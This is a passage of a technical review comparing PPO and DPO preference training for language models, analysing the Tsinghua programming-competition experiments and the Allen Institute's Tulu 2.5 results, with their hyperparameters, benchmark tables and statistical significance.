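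The value model started as a copy of the reward model, so it could already score finished answers. Answers could be at most 1,024 tokens long, and any answer cut off at the limit received a large negative reward, such as −10, whatever its content. This teaches the policy to finish its answers. None of the four other implementations had such a penalty, and only one started its value model from the reward model. Ivison and colleagues did not remove these two choices one at a time, so their contribution is unknown.

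They tried up to three passes through the prompts, but more than one brought no improvement and sometimes made training collapse. Several rounds of updates on the same answers also made training unstable. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, ran PPO for five passes on chat data and 16 on programming problems, then kept the version that scored best on validation data. This makes long runs less risky, because a version from before a late collapse can still be used.

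### Why a larger batch helped in only one study

To speed up PPO's slow generation step, Ivison and colleagues tried producing 512 answers at once. They used Tulu 2 13B and the prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs based on GPT-4's ratings. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, but their average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

This does not necessarily contradict Xu and colleagues' advice to use batches of at least 512, because the two teams enlarged different things. Ivison and colleagues needed about 900 updates for training to converge, so they kept the number of updates fixed by splitting the 512 answers into eight groups of 64 and making one update on each. Each update was as noisy as before, and by the eighth the policy had already changed seven times since it generated the answers. Xu and colleagues split their 512 answers into four groups,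 so each update averaged over 128. They do not report whether they held the number of updates fixed when they varied the batch size.

PPO implementations usually calculate the token probabilities and the value model's predictions once for the whole batch. When Ivison and colleagues initially did this with 512 prompts, training became severely unstable because the value model did not learn fast enough to provide reliable advantages. Recalculating both before every update fixed this. But the ratio $\rho$ then compares the current policy with itself instead of with the version that wrote the answer, so it no longer corrects for the answer having come from an older policy.

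They also tried generating several answers to each prompt, which made each update average over more of them:

| Prompts per batch | Answers per prompt | Answers per update | Updates per batch | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 64 | 8 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 128 | 8 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

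Doubling the answers per update from 64 to 128, with the answers equally outdated, made no difference. The last run recovered half of the loss, but it had more answers per update and fewer updates per batch, so either could be the reason. Ivison and colleagues conclude that PPO works best when the current policy writes every answer. The evidence for this is thin, because the whole effect of the larger batch is 0.6 points, and the same setup as in the first row scored 62.2 in their main comparison, half a point higher.

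The tasks also differed. Xu and colleagues found that a large batch helped in programming, where the reward is all or nothing. On HH-RLHF, where a learned reward model scored the answers as in Tulu 2.5, their score stayed at 0.716 when they increased the batch size. Neither study found that a larger batch helped when a learned reward model scored the answers.

### How strong the KL penalty should be

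Xu and colleagues varied $\beta$ for both methods. The chat rows below show the OpenAssistant score on HH-RLHF, and the programming rows show the average pass@5 on APPS for Code Llama 13B. APPS has no preference pairs, so they used iterative DPO there.

| Method and task | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, chat | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| DPO, chat | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
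| PPO, programming | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| DPO, programming | – | 12.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

DPO has no result at $\beta = 0$ because its loss would then be the same for every policy. On both tasks, the worst PPO result is better than the best DPO result, so a poor choice of $\beta$ within this range cannot explain PPO's lead. Xu and colleagues recommend 0.1 as a value that works well throughout, although for DPO on programming it was slightly worse than the other two. For PPO on chat, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the score by 0.089 points, over seven times the combined gain from the three changes to PPO.

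Ivison and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05 for PPO's penalty coefficient $\beta$. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as $\beta$ shrank, so they chose 0.05. Performance held up better under a weaker penalty when the reward model had 70 billion parameters, and there they chose 0.0325. They take this as a sign that a larger reward model is harder to exploit. The best value also depended on the test. The weakest penalty gave the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, but lowered accuracy on school mathematics. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimising harder for its reward also raised GPT-4's ratings.

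The values of $\beta$ in the two studies are not directly comparable, because the penalty's effect depends on the size of the reward. A reward of 10 for a working program with $\beta=0.1$ leads to the same optimal policy as a reward of 1 with $\beta=0.01$.

### How each team tuned DPO

| DPO setting | Xu and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| β in the main runs | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Other values of β tried | 0.05, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.001 |
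| Learning rate in the main runs | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Other learning rates tried | None reported | 0.000005, 0.00000005 |
| Passes through the data | 2 for chat, 1 for programming | 3 |
| Batch size | Best of several | 32 |

The batch size of 32 comes from the Hugging Face description of one of the Tulu 2.5 models, *tulu v2.5 dpo 13b uf mean*. The $\beta$ of 0.01 is in some doubt. Ivison and colleagues write that they took it from the Zephyr recipe, which Tulu 2 had also followed, but the Tulu 2 paper, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), gives 0.1, so one of the two papers must contain an error.

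Xu and colleagues put more effort into PPO than into DPO. They developed PPO's three changes on the same benchmarks they used for the final comparison, and they describe choosing the best checkpoint only for PPO. They did help DPO with extra fine-tuning, cleaner data and repeated rounds. But they report no test of its learning rate, the setting that had limited DPO's results until autumn 2023. Their rate was twice the one Ivison and colleagues preferred, which may be why DPO's programming results got worse during training. Their sweep over $\beta$ does not rule this out, and it omitted 0.01, the value Ivison and colleagues found best.

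PPO also had a moving reference model, while offline DPO had a fixed one. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), published in the same month, introduced a version of DPO that updates the reference model during training, either by blending the policy into it at every step or by replacing it at intervals. In a small demonstration, ordinary DPO made answers outside the data more probable, and the new version made them less probable. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO replaced its reference model after each round, but it changed the training answers at the same time.

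Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute divided their tuning effort more evenly between the two methods. They tuned both in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and based their DPO recipe on settings that had already produced strong models. They ran more experiments for PPO, but it also has more settings to tune. DPO's chosen $\beta$ and learning rate lie in the middle of the ranges tested, whereas PPO's penalty coefficient of 0.05 lies at the upper edge, so a stronger penalty might have worked better.

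However, their search for DPO was coarse, with neighbouring values ten times apart, and they also applied the pilot settings to other datasets. Later work, including *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026), found that the best settings can change with the dataset. This matters more for Tulu 2.5 than for the programming results, because PPO's average lead in Tulu 2.5 was under one point, and a modest improvement in either method's settings could change that.

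Lambert, a co-author of the Tulu 2.5 paper, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that the paper aimed to find out whether the team could get PPO to work about as well as people in industry claimed. He added that early attempts to use PPO with base models other than Llama 2 had been less successful. The settings may therefore suit the models the team developed them on better than other models.

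## April 2024: programming competitions

Xu and colleagues found that their largest programming model solved fewer competition problems after DPO than before it, but many more after PPO. They trained three sizes of Code Llama (7, 13 and 34 billion parameters) on two collections of problems, APPS and CodeContests. The scores depend on whether a program passes its tests, not on a judge's taste.

### The two collections of problems

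Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, gathered 10,000 problems from public practice and contest sites such as Codewars and Codeforces. Each problem has a description in ordinary English, averaging 293 words, and tests that compare a program's output with the correct output. Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, need no complicated algorithm. Interview problems resemble the questions in a technical job interview and may involve trees or graphs. Competition problems are at the level of the most advanced school and university contests.

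Half the problems are for training and half for testing. The test half contains 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview and 1,000 competition problems. The training half has a different mix, with 2,639 introductory, 2,000 interview and only 361 competition problems.

DeepMind built CodeContests to train and test AlphaCode, a programming system described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). It has 13,328 training problems, 117 validation problems and 165 test problems. It also includes correct and incorrect programs that people submitted. An average training problem comes with 281 Python programs, 47% of them correct, and several hundred more in C++ and Java. The test problems all appeared after the training and validation problems, so AlphaCode could not have seen their solutions in training.

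### Rewards and preference pairs

PPO needed no reward model because the tests determined the reward. A program that passed every test received 10, and any other program received 0, even if it failed only one test.

A reward this large leaves the KL penalty with little influence on where training should end. In the formula for the best possible policy, a lead of 10 points at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the relative probability of an answer by

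$$e^{10/0.1}=e^{100}\approx 3\times 10^{43}$$

If the reference model has any realistic chance of writing a working program, the best policy almost never writes a failing one. The penalty can still slow training toward that policy.

To make preference pairs for APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs from the model for each problem and ran the tests on them. They used a program that passed as the chosen answer and one that failed as the rejected answer. When all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer.

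In the pairs with a dataset solution, a person wrote the chosen program and the model wrote the rejected one. The two therefore differ in style as well as correctness, and DPO can reduce its loss by learning the style rather than correctness. Such pairs may have been common. If the 34-billion-parameter SFT model did as well on the training problems as on the test problems, all five of its programs failed on about three quarters of the training problems. The true share may be lower, because models usually do better on problems whose solutions they were trained on.

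On CodeContests, offline DPO trained on pairs of programs from the dataset, with a correct program as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. The model being trained had written neither, so according to the distribution-shift argument, DPO should do worst in this setting.

### Results on APPS

The table shows the share of test problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts (pass@5). The last row is the average across levels, weighted by the number of problems in each.

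| Level | Test problems | SFT model | Iterative DPO | PPO | PPO's lead over iterative DPO | PPO's score divided by iterative DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 1,000 | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% | 10.2 points | 1.3 |
| Interview | 3,000 | 10.1% | 9.3% | 18.0% | 8.7 points | 1.9 |
| Competition | 1,000 | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% | 5.4 points | 2.5 |
| All | 5,000 | 14.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% | 8.3 points | 1.6 |

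As the problems get harder, PPO's lead over DPO shrinks in percentage points but grows as a ratio. The lead in points had to shrink, because PPO solved only 9.1% of the competition problems and could not have led by 10.2 points even if DPO had solved none. The ratio better shows how much PPO helped on hard problems, though it exaggerates small differences when both scores are near zero.

PPO solved 1,075 of the 5,000 problems, the SFT model 728 and iterative DPO 658. The gap between PPO and DPO is much too large to come from the choice of test problems. The standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points at the introductory level and about 1 at the competition level. These standard errors do not include variation between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

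PPO's advantage depended heavily on model size. With 7 billion parameters, PPO did not beat the SFT model. With 13 billion, it averaged 15.1% across the levels, compared with 12.0% for iterative DPO. Moving from 13 to 34 billion parameters added 6.4 points to PPO's average but only 1.2 to iterative DPO's.

One explanation is that PPO needs working programs to reinforce, and a small model writes few of them. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) later reported results that loosely fit this. It used PPO to train Meta's Llama 3.1 models on CodeContests, letting each model see which tests its program had failed and try again. Given three independent attempts without feedback, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 30.3% of the test problems, up from 26.2% before training, but the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 11.8% to 9.7%. The smaller model's decline may come from the lack of feedback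 and not from its size, because the training rewarded repairing a program after feedback. With feedback, it improved from 10.5% to 16.0%.

### Changing the reference model

Xu and colleagues also changed the reference model for the 13-billion-parameter runs on APPS. DPO's average rose from 0.24% to 12.8%, while PPO's rose from 13.8% to 15.1%. They cite these results to support the distribution-shift argument.

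A score of 0.24% is 12 problems out of 5,000. The reference model can't have been that weak, since PPO reached 13.8% with it and must have found working programs to learn from. DPO evidently depended far more than PPO on a good reference model.

Some of PPO's robustness may come from updating its reference model during training, which gradually replaces a poor starting point, whereas DPO's reference model stayed fixed within each round.

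The DPO score of 12.8% is also 0.8 points higher than the 12.0% in the main results for the same model size. Differences of less than one point between DPO results on APPS are therefore hard to interpret, but PPO leads DPO by more than that at 13 billion parameters, whichever DPO score is used.

### Results on CodeContests

For the test problems, Xu and colleagues used 10@1k, a measure from the AlphaCode paper. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem but may submit only ten. It can choose them using the example tests in the problem description, which human contestants also see. The problem counts as solved if any of the ten passes the hidden tests.

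Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 programs pass the example tests and five of those are fully correct. Ten picked at random from the 50 will include a correct one 69% of the time, compared with 5% for ten picked at random from all 1,000. So a model that only sometimes writes a correct program can still score well on 10@1k, provided the example tests filter out most of the incorrect ones.

| Model | 10@1k on the test set | Approximate number of problems, out of 165 |
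|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode 41B with clustering | 16.4% | 27 |
| Code Llama 34B, SFT | 15.2% | 25 |
| Code Llama 34B, offline DPO | 0.0% | 0 |
| Code Llama 34B, iterative DPO | 3.2% | 5 |
| Code Llama 34B, PPO | 22.4% | 37 |

PPO solved about 12 more problems than the SFT model. Offline DPO solved none, although it started from a model that could solve about 25. Iterative DPO, which trained on newer programs, recovered only a small part of that loss, at least in this setup.

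### The comparison with AlphaCode

Xu and colleagues present PPO's 22.4% as a new state of the art, ahead of AlphaCode's 16.4%. The 41-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode also grouped programs that behaved alike ("clustering") to avoid wasting its ten submissions on near-duplicates.

PPO's lead over AlphaCode is less secure than it looks, because it amounts to only about ten problems. On the validation set, Gehring and colleagues list AlphaCode ahead, at 21.0% to PPO's 19.7%. On the two sets combined, PPO solved about 60 of 282 problems and AlphaCode about 52.

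The two systems also started from different models. Code Llama appeared in 2023, well after people had published solutions to the test problems, so its original training data may include some of them, which the dates rule out for AlphaCode. This overlap could inflate PPO's lead over AlphaCode, but it cannot explain PPO's lead over DPO, because both started from the same Code Llama model.

Stronger systems than AlphaCode also existed by 2024. AlphaCodium, which wraps GPT-4 in steps for testing and repairing programs, solved 29% of the test problems with five submissions chosen from 100 programs. AlphaCode reached 29.6% when it generated 100,000 programs per problem instead of 1,000. PPO's result was strong for its model size and number of samples.

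AlphaCode is more useful as evidence about DPO. Its developers also trained on human programs collected beforehand, including incorrect ones. They added a line to each problem description stating whether the program that followed was correct, and trained the model to predict correctness as well. At test time, the line always specified a correct program. For a 1-billion-parameter model on the validation problems, this raised 10@1k from 6.8% to 10.6%. Adding GOLD, an offline reinforcement learning method that concentrates on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, raised it to 12.4%.

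So wrong programs written by other people can help a model, even without any newly generated answers, and the data alone can't explain DPO's score of zero. AlphaCode learned from wrong programs under a separate label, whereas DPO lowers their probability. A wrong submission often shares most of its text with a correct one, so this may lower the correct one's probability too. Nobody measured whether this happened in the Tsinghua runs.

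### What a score of zero means

DPO's score of zero looks like the result of a broken training run. The model would have scored 15.2% without any DPO updates. Anyone who wanted to use the model would have noticed the damage and gone back to an earlier version, changed the settings or kept the SFT model.

The size of PPO's advantage depends on the baseline. On the CodeContests test set, PPO leads the DPO run by 22.4 points but the SFT model by only 7.2. On APPS, its average lead is 8.3 points over DPO and 6.9 over the SFT model, with leads over the SFT model of 5.8, 7.9 and 5.2 points from the easiest level to the hardest. The smaller margins better describe what a developer would gain by using PPO, since the developer could always use the SFT model instead.

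Xu and colleagues concluded in their conference talk that DPO "usually fails to tackle hard tasks like code generation". The APPS results give this some support, because iterative DPO ended below the SFT model at all three levels even though it learned partly from programs the model had written. They recommend repeatedly generating new answers and labels when using DPO, but it still failed here when they did so. However, they didn't test other learning rates, so the experiments don't show whether DPO fails on hard tasks or only needed smaller updates.

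Later work showed that DPO does not always fail on these problems. The experiments in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) began with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on solutions that GPT-4o had written. The model then wrote several programs per problem, the APPS tests sorted them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. This table gives the share of APPS problems solved on the first attempt:

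| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 37.8% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| DPO | 36.2% | 13.3% | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Further rounds, with more problems and tests | 40.9% | 15.9% | 6.9% | 19.1% |

One round of DPO lowered the model's score by 1.6 points on introductory problems but raised it by 1.7 and 1.2 points on the two harder levels. The recipe in the last row also used a version of DPO that learns from unfinished programs, and its tests came from the model's own majority answers, so repetition alone does not explain the extra gain. Still, this DPO-based recipe improved on the SFT model at every level of APPS, which iterative DPO did not do in the Tsinghua experiments.

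In the later experiments, the model wrote both programs in every pair, whereas the Tsinghua experiments used a dataset solution whenever all five attempts failed. This difference may matter. The later experiments also started from a stronger model. They did not include a PPO run, so PPO might still have outperformed DPO there.

### Unequal training

PPO made up to 16 passes over the problems and DPO made one, so PPO had more newly written programs to learn from. If PPO wrote one program per problem on each pass, 16 passes over the APPS training problems produced 80,000 programs, compared with 25,000 from DPO's single round of five programs per problem. The tests labelled every program, so PPO may have learned from several times as many labelled answers.

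DPO got worse as Xu and colleagues trained it, so running it for longer on the same pairs is unlikely to have helped. It might have done better with as many new, tested programs as PPO had and a lower learning rate to keep it stable. Iterative DPO is a partial test of this, but the comparison did not match the number of programs each method could learn from.

The inequality is partly fair, because PPO is designed to keep producing its own training data, which in programming takes only computing time. A developer with plenty of computing power would want to know which method uses it best, but one with a fixed budget would want the methods compared on the same number of tested programs, and the results do not settle that case.

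### How exact the reward was

Programming suits PPO particularly well because test results are harder for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model's scores. DPO gained less from this because it made only one pass. In response to the objection that programming favors PPO, the team points to its chat experiment, where PPO used a learned reward model and still beat DPO. That result supports a PPO lead outside programming, but it doesn't show whether PPO would keep its lead in programming with a less accurate reward.

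The tests were not perfect either. The APPS training problems have an average of only 5.16 tests each, according to *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, compared with 21.2 for the test problems. About 890 of the 5,000 test problems have just two tests. Hendrycks and colleagues checked 12 of these problems where a small model's program had passed both tests, and found that eight of the programs were wrong. They put the false-positive rate below 1% because they divided by all the two-test problems, most of which the model had failed, rather than by the number of programs that passed.

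AlphaCode's developers similarly inspected one accepted program for each of 50 APPS problems that a 1-billion-parameter model had solved, and found that 60% of the programs were wrong. The model had written 10,000 programs per problem, which makes it far more likely that a wrong program will pass by chance than with five attempts. On CodeContests, to which they had added many generated tests, 4% of the inspected programs were wrong.

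The competition level of APPS is probably the most affected by weak tests. Many of the problems with two tests come from the site Kattis, and Hendrycks and colleagues put them in the test set because they had too few competition problems. The small AlphaCode model solved 7.1% of the competition problems within five attempts but only 5.2% of the supposedly easier interview problems. PPO's ratio of 2.5 at the competition level is therefore less trustworthy than its ratios at the other two levels. PPO also trained longest against weak tests, so it had the most opportunity to learn ways to pass them. But its improvement on CodeContests, where a test problem has about 200 tests, suggests that most of the gain was real.

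The CodeContests tests used in training were weaker than the 4% implies. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports that the original tests reject only 76% to 78% of wrong C++ programs across 2,000 problems. They also reject 15% of correct programs on problems with several acceptable outputs. *CodeContests+* (2025) describes a more accurate replacement with a quarter as many tests. Offline DPO learned from human programs already marked right or wrong, so flaws in the tests are unlikely to explain its score of zero. If anything, PPO had the noisier signal on CodeContests.

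The evidence on how much such errors harm training is mixed. *CodeContests+* and *CodeContests-O* (2026), which rebuilt the tests again, both report better results from reinforcement learning with improved tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, with the hypothesis and margin fixed in advance. One model was trained on tests that accepted some wrong programs, and the other on a hardened set. After 400 steps, the second model was ahead by only 0.20 points on held-out problems, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. A reward can apparently contain many errors and still be accurate enough for this kind of training.

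### Later scores on the same problems

Newer models soon passed these results, though their evaluations didn't compare PPO with DPO. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 34.0% of the APPS problems with one attempt each, while the earlier PPO model solved 21.5% with five. On CodeContests, Gehring and colleagues measured 50.3% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct before further training and 54.5% after training it with PPO. Llama submitted ten programs chosen from 100, while the earlier PPO model's 22.4% used 1,000, but Llama could see the results of the example tests and revise its work. Today's strongest models score well above both GPT-4o and Llama.

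## June 2024: the Tulu 2.5 experiments

On the competition problems, PPO's reward came from running each program on tests, which a learned reward model can only approximate. Ivison and colleagues instead gave PPO a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that DPO used, and they measured general skills as well as programming. PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets they tried, but by an average of only 0.7 points out of 100.

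### The starting model and the datasets

Every run in the main comparison started from Tulu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that the Allen Institute had fine-tuned on example answers. The team first trained this model with DPO on 14 preference datasets. They picked the best dataset from each kind of source: StackExchange from the web, HH-RLHF from human annotators and UltraFeedback from language models. They also added votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and Nectar, the second-best dataset overall.

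| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs in the first DPO runs | Pairs in the comparison with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on question-and-answer sites | 500,000 | 60,908 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Visitors' votes between two chatbots | 20,465 | 20,465 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 158,530 | 60,908 |
| Nectar | A language model's rankings | 180,099 | 60,908 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings of several qualities, averaged | 60,908 | 60,908 |

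The team cut the three largest datasets down to the size of UltraFeedback because running PPO on all the pairs would have taken too much compute. PPO's reward model had 13 billion parameters, like the policy.

Four of the five datasets were chosen because DPO had done well on them, which biases the selection slightly towards DPO. On the fifth, Chatbot Arena, DPO had left the model worse than before training.

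### The benchmarks

Ivison and colleagues used 11 benchmarks in six categories:

| Category | Benchmarks | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects |
| Reasoning | GSM8K, Big Bench Hard | Solve school mathematics problems; solve varied puzzles in logic and language |
| Coding | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | Write short Python functions that pass tests |
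| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions |
| Safety | ToxiGen, XSTest | Avoid hateful text; refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones that look similar |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 1, AlpacaEval 2, IFEval | Write answers that a model acting as judge prefers; obey instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length |

The "reasoning" category is therefore only half mathematics, and the "coding" problems are much easier than the contest problems in the Tsinghua study. The overall score is the average of the six categories, so TruthfulQA alone makes up a sixth of it and each of the three instruction-following benchmarks an eighteenth.

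### Results by dataset

The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, so a positive number means that PPO did better.

| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
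| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Average | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO's average lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, DPO was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. Training on Chatbot Arena lowered the SFT model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, the PPO model may have stayed safer because it learned the voters' preferences less thoroughly, which would also fit its lower instruction-following score on this dataset. Without the safety category, DPO would have led on Chatbot Arena by 0.9 points.

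Most of PPO's gain over DPO in reasoning comes from the Nectar dataset, and the gain averages only 0.3 points across the other four datasets. Nectar also accounts for most of PPO's deficit in truthfulness. The two models trained on Nectar had almost the same overall score, but the DPO model scored 68.1 for truthfulness and 39.0 for coding, while the PPO model scored 60.1 and 45.6.

Coding is the only category in which PPO won on every dataset. The SFT model's coding score was 45.1, and the two methods moved it as follows:

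| Dataset | Coding after DPO | Change from the SFT model | Coding after PPO | Change from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 42.4 | −2.7 | 46.4 | +1.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 45.9 | +0.8 | 46.4 | +1.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.2 | −0.9 | 45.9 | +0.8 |
| Nectar | 39.0 | −6.1 | 45.6 | +0.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 45.9 | +0.8 | 47.7 | +2.6 |

DPO made the model worse at coding on three datasets, while PPO never did. On average, DPO lowered the coding score by 1.6 points and PPO raised it by 1.3, so DPO's decline accounts for more than half of the 2.9-point gap. The Tsinghua programming results showed the same pattern, but more extreme. Distribution shift may be part of the reason, but it does not predict which datasets lower the score. Other models also wrote the answers in UltraFeedback, yet DPO slightly improved coding there.

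PPO's broadest win is with UltraFeedback, where it leads in five categories and trails negligibly in safety. Both methods also scored highest with this dataset, so a developer would be most likely to choose it. According to Lambert in Interconnects, DPO on HH-RLHF added 1.3 points to the SFT model's average. Replacing HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback added another 2.9, more than twice the 1.2 added by then switching from DPO to PPO.

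### What five pairs can support

Ivison and colleagues call PPO's average improvement significant, with $p<0.05$ in a two-tailed paired t-test. Such a test asks how often differences at least this consistent would turn up by chance if the methods were equally good on average. They do not specify which scores they paired, but the five overall differences give a matching result. These differences are 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.51, so

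$$t=\frac{0.68}{0.51/\sqrt{5}}\approx 3.0$$

With five pairs this corresponds to $p\approx 0.04$, and the 95% confidence interval for PPO's lead runs from 0.05 to 1.31 points.

That is close enough to the 5% threshold for small choices in the analysis to matter. The published overall scores are rounded to one decimal. Recomputing them from the category scores gives differences of 0.52, 1.27, 0.03, 0.32 and 1.22, and raises $p$ to 0.053. Giving equal weight to all 11 benchmarks, instead of to the six categories, increases PPO's average lead to about 1.0 point and lowers $p$ to 0.01. A test that looked only at which method won could not reach the 5% level, because one method or the other would win all five comparisons by chance 6.25% of the time.

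The t-test also assumes the datasets are a random sample from a larger collection, but the team picked them by hand. All five comparisons share one starting model and one set of benchmark questions, so a benchmark quirk that favors PPO's style of answer would affect all five. Each score comes from a single training run, which the team attributed to cost. When they reran the UltraFeedback setup for their batch-size tests, PPO scored half a point lower.

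PPO was probably a little better for this starting model and recipe. Five pairs are too few to estimate the size of its lead precisely, and the category averages are even weaker evidence, since a single dataset can account for most of the difference in an average.

### Cost, and DPO with more pairs

On UltraFeedback, DPO took 9 hours to train, while PPO took three days plus 10 hours for its reward model. PPO's total was about nine times as long, for a gain of 1.2 points. Part of the time difference is due to software. In *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*, slides from a talk about the experiments, Lambert (2024) notes that generation is very slow without specialised tools such as vLLM.

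A developer could instead spend some of that time on training DPO with more pairs. The team's first DPO runs used far more of the three largest datasets, and in each case this DPO model scored higher overall than the PPO model trained on the smaller sample:

| Dataset | DPO, 60,908 pairs | PPO, 60,908 pairs | DPO, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 |
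| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 |

If training time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, DPO would need about 27 hours for all of Nectar, a third of what PPO and its reward model needed for the sample. For the 500,000 StackExchange pairs it would need about 74 hours, still slightly less than PPO.

The margins are as small as those in PPO's favour, and PPO might also have improved with more pairs. The extra data did not fix every weakness. On StackExchange, DPO's truthfulness score rose from 56.2 to 67.4, but its coding score fell further, from 42.4 to 39.6. Still, matching the number of labelled pairs favours the method that gets more out of each pair. That is the right comparison when labels are scarce, but when labels are plentiful and computing is scarce, these results give no reason to prefer PPO.

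### Mathematics and larger reward models

Lambert writes in Interconnects that people in industry had told him off the record that PPO can beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". He does not specify the tests. The team tried a larger reward model and more prompts about reasoning, two ideas they had often heard for improving PPO's results.

The Tulu 2.5 experiments used reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, each trained on UltraFeedback alone and on a mixture of six datasets that included step-by-step judgements of mathematics. The policy still had 13 billion parameters and wrote answers to the UltraFeedback prompts. The *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 PPO 13B*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published with one of these models, gives the corresponding DPO scores.

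| Method | Reward model | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | None | 46.0% | 10.4% | 56.8 |
| DPO | None | 50.5% | 16.0% | 61.0 |
| PPO | 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0% | 26.1% | 62.2 |
| PPO | 13B, mixture | 51.0% | 25.7% | 61.6 |
| PPO | 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0% | 26.7% | 62.8 |
| PPO | 70B, mixture | 51.5% | 31.6% | 61.8 |

With the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, PPO led DPO on GSM8K by 2.5 points, the same as the maximum mathematics gain given in the paper's abstract. All the GSM8K scores in the table are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test had 200 questions and that PPO led by five of them. A score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 2.5-point lead could easily be chance.

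The larger UltraFeedback reward model raised PPO's lead over DPO to 7.5 points, or 15 questions. This is stronger evidence of a real difference, but the comparison is less closely matched. Both methods learned from the same labelled pairs, but PPO also used a reward model five times the size of the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to enlarge, so the ability to use a larger one is a real advantage of PPO, though it does not come from PPO's update rule.

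Better reward models did not reliably produce better policies. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture instead of UltraFeedback raised its score from 61.0 to 79.8 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly. But the policy's overall score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. The team also had the SFT model write 16 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the benchmarks that call for long answers, this improved the SFT model's average by 5.8 points with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model and by 10.3 with the larger one. After PPO training with those two reward models, the policies differed by only 0.6 points overall, and most of that difference came from GSM8K.

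Extra prompts, which PPO can use without labelled answers, helped only when they closely resembled the test. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the best policy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse on mathematics prompts than on the UltraFeedback prompts it was trained on. Mixing mathematics and coding prompts into the general set lowered the overall score by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models.

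Even the best PPO model finished only 1.8 points ahead of DPO, a much smaller margin than Lambert had heard about. In his slides, he sums up the state of knowledge as "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

### The chain-of-thought explanation

Ivison and colleagues noticed that models trained with PPO were far more likely than those trained with DPO to use *chain-of-thought* reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before the final answer. The PPO models did this on mathematics and reasoning problems even when the prompt contained no worked examples. The team suggests that this may explain PPO's gains in reasoning.

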